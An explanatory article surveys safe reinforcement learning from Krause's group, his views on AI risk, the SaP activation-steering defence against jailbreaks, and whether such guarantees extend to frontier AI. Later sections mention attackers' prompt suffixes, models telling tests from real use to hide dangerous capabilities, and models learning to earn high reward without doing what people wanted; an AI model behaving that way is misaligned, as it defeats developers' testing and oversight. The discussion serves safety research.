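Camera images used to steer a robot have far too many dimensions for a grid, and planning with a Gaussian process at every step is slow. The group's recent methods make the problem manageable by changing the definition of safety. Each unsafe event has a cost, such as 1 for a collision, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode does not exceed a limit d. The proofs still cover the learning period, showing that, with high probability, every policy the system tries stays within this limit.

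This is a return to the weaker kind of guarantee, which holds only in expectation. If each collision counts as 1, a policy that crashes once in every ten episodes satisfies a limit of 0.1. Koller, Krause and colleagues had criticised this notion of safety in 2019 because it permits large and frequent violations. The user can compensate by setting a strict limit, such as 0.001, which allows a collision in at most one episode in a thousand. But then someone has to supply a starting policy that is already that reliable.

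*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gave the first result of this kind to cover both safety and learning time for systems with continuous states and actions. The algorithm admits a policy if the policy's expected cost stays within the limit under the worst model consistent with the data. For a fixed number of episodes it tries the admitted policies that lead into the most uncertain situations, and then it maximises the reward. Theorem 4.8 states that every episode respects the limit and that the final policy comes close to the best one the algorithm can safely reach. The theorem requires a known bound on the RKHS norm, a Lipschitz constant and an initial set of safe policies.

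In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tests with Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that ignored the model's uncertainty did. For tasks with camera images, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty. This version broke the limits far less than the methods they compared it with, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety did not count. The researchers compare the warm-up to supervised practice and note that it supplied less than 5 percent of the data, but it is still part of the learning period that safe exploration was meant to cover.

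### Learning on a real race car

The group has since trained policies directly on a small remote-controlled race car, which must reach a goal behind some tyres without hitting them. The controller acts 60 times a second, and delays in the steering and the position measurements make the task harder.

Wendl and colleagues avoid the unsafe warm-up by starting from a cautious policy prepared in a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, tracks the cost incurred so far in each episode. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the learner took that action and the cautious policy then took over. The learner can try things that the cautious policy never would, as long as this total stays within the limit. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 1 and the car has already incurred 0.4, the learner may act when the estimate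 is 0.5, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 0.7.

SOOPER comes with a proof that every episode respects the limit on expected cost with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the average shortfall from the best safe policy tends to zero. The main new assumption is that the cautious policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start. The proof also still assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm. In five training runs on the car, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

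Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tackle a different weakness. Finding the worst model consistent with the data is usually intractable, so earlier programs approximated it by rules of thumb that the proofs did not cover. Their method draws M complete models at random from the Gaussian process and admits a policy only if it stays within the limit, with a small margin, in every one of them. If M is large enough, at least one of these models is probably close to the real machine, so a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in reality. The proof requires

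M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−q(B²/2 + φ))),

where q is the number of state variables, B the norm limit, and φ a positive number that grows with the accuracy required. For four state variables, a norm limit of 3 and a δ of 5 percent, M is nearly 200 million even if φ is set to zero. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice. The method thus replaces one gap between proof and program with another.

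On the race car, they measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. They trained the system on recordings of real drives and then let it learn on the track. In three training runs, it earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs.

These experiments show that the methods can work on fast, imperfectly modelled hardware, which the 2017 pendulum experiment could not show. They do not test the theorems directly, because both teams used ensembles of neural networks on the car and nobody has proved that the disagreement between the networks is large enough to cover their errors. Three or five training runs would also be too few to reveal a rare failure. Both teams list as open problems that the car needs a reset after every episode and that the guarantee limits an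 average instead of ruling out particular dangerous states.

### Whether the starting policy is safe

A policy that meets safety constraints in a simulator may violate them on a real robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for robots that cannot be trained in the real world first. The method trains a policy in many simulators with different physical properties and adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever their predictions of what happens next differ, so the policy learns to avoid those situations. The paper proves that a policy which keeps the penalized cost within the safety limit will also meet that limit on the real robot, provided the penalty is at least as large as the extra cost that the simulators' errors could cause. On two robotic platforms, the policies satisfied the safety constraints without any real-world training.

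Nobody can calculate the necessary penalty without data from the real robot, so the program uses the disagreement between the simulators' predictions, multiplied by a constant. If the simulators share a mistake, their predictions will agree. For example, if all of them model the floor as dry, the penalty stays small where the robot is about to slip.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), the Oxford researchers Tangri and Calliess object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and does not certify a particular policy on a particular machine. They propose testing each new policy on recordings of an older, safe policy already running on the machine. If the new policy would choose a recorded action twice as often as the old one did, the costs that followed count double. The new policy replaces the old one only if a cautious upper estimate of its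 expected cost is below the limit. An inaccurate simulator can therefore delay a deployment but cannot make it unsafe. The test requires that the old policy sometimes take the actions the new one favours, since the recordings otherwise contain no evidence about them.

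## Krause's public positions on AI risk, and whether the guarantees reach frontier AI

Krause appears never to have said publicly whether guarantees like these could cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. His clearest remarks on AI risk come from two interviews, both several model generations old. His group's closest technical work, a 2025 paper on language models, offers no guarantee.

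### Two interviews, from 2021 and 2023

The earlier interview, ETH Board's *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, probably dates from July 2021, nine months after ETH opened its AI Center. It introduces Krause as the 2021 recipient of the Rössler Prize, and Science|Business (2021) refers to an ETH News piece with him from 1 July 2021. Krause said that one can judge whether an AI system is trustworthy only in the context of a specific application. A bad film recommendation does little harm, while a self-driving car or a medical system needs to be much more reliable. He did not think it essential to know exactly how a system reaches a decision, since nobody can trace human decisions to their neurobiological causes either.

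When the interviewer brought up Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot get rid of the spirits he has summoned, Krause said he was "more concerned about current technologies being used blindly or abused". He also said AI was very far from matching the human ability to transfer knowledge between domains. General-purpose models have since closed much of that gap, so the interview is weak evidence of what he thinks in 2026.

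In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Krause opposed the pause in *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, published by ETH News. He doubted that anyone could enforce it against such large commercial and strategic interests. He argued that developers could carry on in secret, making it almost impossible for outsiders to examine the training data for bias and flaws. He wanted more fundamental research on safer systems instead, and more work across disciplines on using them well.

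The letter had already addressed part of this by calling for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree to one quickly. Its supporters also argue that the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than software. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the institute's follow-up paper, recommended regulating access to computing power. No pause took place, so neither side's prediction about enforcement has been tested. Krause was right to worry about closed research, but research became more secretive even without a pause. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and the details of its training data from its technical report, published the same month as the letter.

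In the same interview, Krause called misinformation a real risk. It annoyed him that the public debate did not separate such risks from "science fiction", meaning machines taking over the world. He does not appear to have discussed the subject in an interview since, in English or German. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) gives one indirect sign of his later thinking. It cites research on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent harm even from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend), and presents its own method as a possible contribution to that research. This does not show that he has changed his mind, because a researcher can take that precaution and still consider a takeover far-fetched.

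### Advisory roles

Krause was a Senior Adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues' *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists him in that role, as does the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January. His name does not appear in the October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), or in the second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February.

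The Senior Advisers, a panel of government nominees, and reviewers from industry and civil society reviewed a consolidated draft of the second edition. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Krause's earlier role therefore shows that he was willing to help assess the evidence, but not that he agrees with the report's conclusions.

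Krause also sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members served in a personal capacity. The same caution applies to their joint final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which recommended an international scientific panel on AI. The UN has since created the panel.

The open Swiss language model Apertus, first released in September 2025, fits the preference for open research that Krause expressed in 2023, because its developers document its training data, source code and development process. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, names Imanol Schlag of the ETH AI Center and Martin Jaggi of EPFL as the project's leaders. Krause's known connection with the model is that he helps to steer the Swiss AI Initiative, which produced it.

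### A safe set inside a language model

Chen and colleagues apply the idea of a safe set to language models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has extracted from the text so far. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), learns which regions of the space of possible activations are associated with unsafe text and steers the model away from them. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and works in four steps.

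1. The researchers run texts labelled safe or unsafe through the model and record the activations of one layer.
2. A small added network, the concept encoder, turns the activations into a list of features f, most of them close to zero for any given text.
3. Training finds K flat boundaries, called facets, each of the form φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ. It pushes safe examples inside every facet and each unsafe example outside at least one. The region inside all the facets is the polytope, which serves as the safe set.
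4. While the model writes, the program checks the features before every new token (a word or part of a word). If they lie outside the polytope, it looks for the smallest change to the activations that would bring them back inside, and the model continues from there.

Suppose there were only two features and one facet, 0.6f₁ + 0.8f₂ ≤ 1. A text with both features at 1 scores 1.4, which violates this constraint. Ignoring the encoder, the smallest correction is to lower f₂ by 0.5, which brings the score to 1. Lowering f₁ instead would require a reduction of about 0.67.

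Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three small models with nine kinds of attack, meaning prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. For each model, they trained the polytope on examples of the three most effective attacks, leaving out the one they reserved for evaluation. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without SaP (%) | With SaP (%) |
|---|---|---|
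| Llama2-7B | 12.92 | 0.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57 | 11.81 |

The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, hardly changed. Some facets also specialised, one in kidnapping and another in bullying, although the training labels were only "safe" and "unsafe". An ordinary neural network of the same size classified the test examples more accurately but was a worse defence when the researchers used it for steering.

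Chen and colleagues report that under many attacks SaP made Ministral's answers incoherent. An attack that produces nonsense has failed, so part of the improvement in Ministral's figures may come from incoherent answers rather than safer ones.

SaP has no counterpart to SafeOpt's Theorem 1. It started from the result that if several policies each keep their expected cost within a limit, any random mixture of them does too, so a learner can treat everything "between" known safe policies as safe. Computing that region exactly is infeasible for a language model. With 4,096 activations, as in Llama2-7B, the standard algorithm's running time grows as the number of examples raised to the power 2,048. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to learn the boundary, but it can put unsafe text on the safe side. It misjudged roughly 9 to 16 percent of test examples, depending on the model.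 They say that SaP lacks a rigorous theory and that the known results on learning polytopes depend on strong assumptions that are hard to verify.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by other researchers, improves the detector but does not supply the missing theory. The researchers trained a separate set of facets for each of 14 categories of harm. On a newer model, two facets were enough for 12 of the categories, with accuracies of about 95 to 99 percent. They did not test the classifiers against attackers. Even at 99 percent accuracy, a service that screened a million messages a day would misjudge 10,000.

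Work at the ETH AI Center has also applied active learning, Krause's original subject, to language models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects which data to collect on people's preferences between answers, which makes alignment training cheaper because developers need fewer human judgements. The paper warns that stronger reward models, which score a model's answers during training, may increase the risk that the model learns to earn high scores without doing what people wanted.

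### Testing the assumptions on frontier AI

The following comparison is an inference from the assumptions of the SafeOpt and 2017 theorems, taken one at a time. Krause has not published it.

Both methods need a safety limit on something the system can measure. A drone's height is available as soon as it lands. If a chatbot explains a step in making a toxin, the harm may come months later, or never, and nothing in the conversation records it. Developers can measure a substitute, such as a classifier's score, but then the guarantee covers the score rather than the harm. Some of what AI agents do is easier to measure, such as how much money they spend or which files they change. Krause remarked in 2021 that requirements for reliability depend on the application. If so, a model with millions of different uses has no single threshold h for an engineer to set.

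The only safe start that is easy to supply is a model that refuses every request, which is harmless but useless. A more realistic start is an older model with a good record and few permissions, to which the developer gradually adds permissions, much as SafeOpt expands its safe set. A new model, however, is a different system and may do things the old one never did. Tangri and Calliess's test for robots has the same limitation.

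The smoothness assumption fails more clearly for language models. SafeOpt can extrapolate from one setting to the next because a small change in the gains has a limited effect. But attackers routinely find short strings that, when added to a prompt, make a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Krause described the same weakness in image recognition in 2021, saying that a sticker on a road sign can be enough to make a system misread it. A neural network does have a Lipschitz constant, but any upper bound that can be proved for a large network is likely to be so high that testing one prompt would certify almost nothing about similar prompts. SafeOpt also becomes impractical beyond about three parameters, and a frontier model has billions.

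The theorems also require confidence intervals that contain the true value, and nobody knows how to compute such intervals for a language model's behaviour. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. According to *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), this fails when an overconfident model repeats the same wrong answer. Different models disagree more on those wrong answers, so comparing models helps. ActSafe's ensemble also relies on disagreement between models, and neither method detects mistakes that all the models share. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) that methods for estimating uncertainty also fail when a question is ambiguous, as is common in ordinary language. Even perfect calibration about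 facts would not show that a model is safe, because a model can be rightly certain of an answer that is dangerous to give.

The last assumption, a fixed environment, may be the hardest to replace. SafeOpt learns a function that stays the same throughout. Unlike the wind acting on a drone, attackers deliberately search for a model's weak points. Suppose a model gives harmful help in response to one prompt in a million. A test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a prompt, while an attacker who can automatically try three million has a 95 percent chance, and can then share the prompt with others. The model's behaviour may also depend on whether it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A Gaussian process fitted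 to test measurements would then be learning a different function from the one that describes the model's behaviour in real use.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers think proofs can still apply to advanced AI if the whole system is designed for them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. SafeOpt is a small example of this scheme. Its world model is the Gaussian process and the limit on the norm, its specification is the threshold h, and Theorem 1 serves as the verifier.

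The case for the proposal is that testing can never cover every situation, whereas a proof can cover all those that the world model describes. Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof applies to the model, not the world. The threats people worry about most involve things like human biology, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless. Dalrymple and his co-authors hope that AI will help build the necessary models and that a world model can represent its own uncertainty. Krause's group already does something close to this for single machines, but it remains a hope for biology or human society.

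Two of the proposal's best-known supporters have since qualified their views. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell still says that companies should have to prove their systems safe and beneficial, but concedes that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft. Dalrymple has moved away from the formal verification programme he led at the British research agency ARIA, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He still considers verified software and the tools for producing proofs essential, but no longer finds global coordination on the safe use of AI plausible. His reason is thus at least partly political, and does not amount to accepting Dickson's argument.

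AI systems now write very large computer-checked proofs, which greatly weakens the old objection that proofs about complex systems would be too long for anyone to write. But a proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. A computer-checked proof of SafeOpt's theorem would not protect the drone if an engineer set the limit on the norm too low, even though the proof would still be valid. An engineer would still have to choose the limit and the model.

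Such guarantees are therefore most plausibly useful for controls placed around an AI system. Suppose an AI agent runs a factory furnace but can change the temperature only through a controller with a proven upper limit. The limit would hold whatever the agent requested, provided that the model of the furnace was correct and the agent could not bypass the controller. The proof would not cover the agent's other actions, such as sending emails to the plant manager.

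Assurance for frontier models currently rests largely on tests before release, added safeguards and the developers' own plans for managing risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks that year for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law. None of these measures provides a proven limit on the probability of a violation like the δ in Krause's theorems, which applies when the theorems' assumptions hold.
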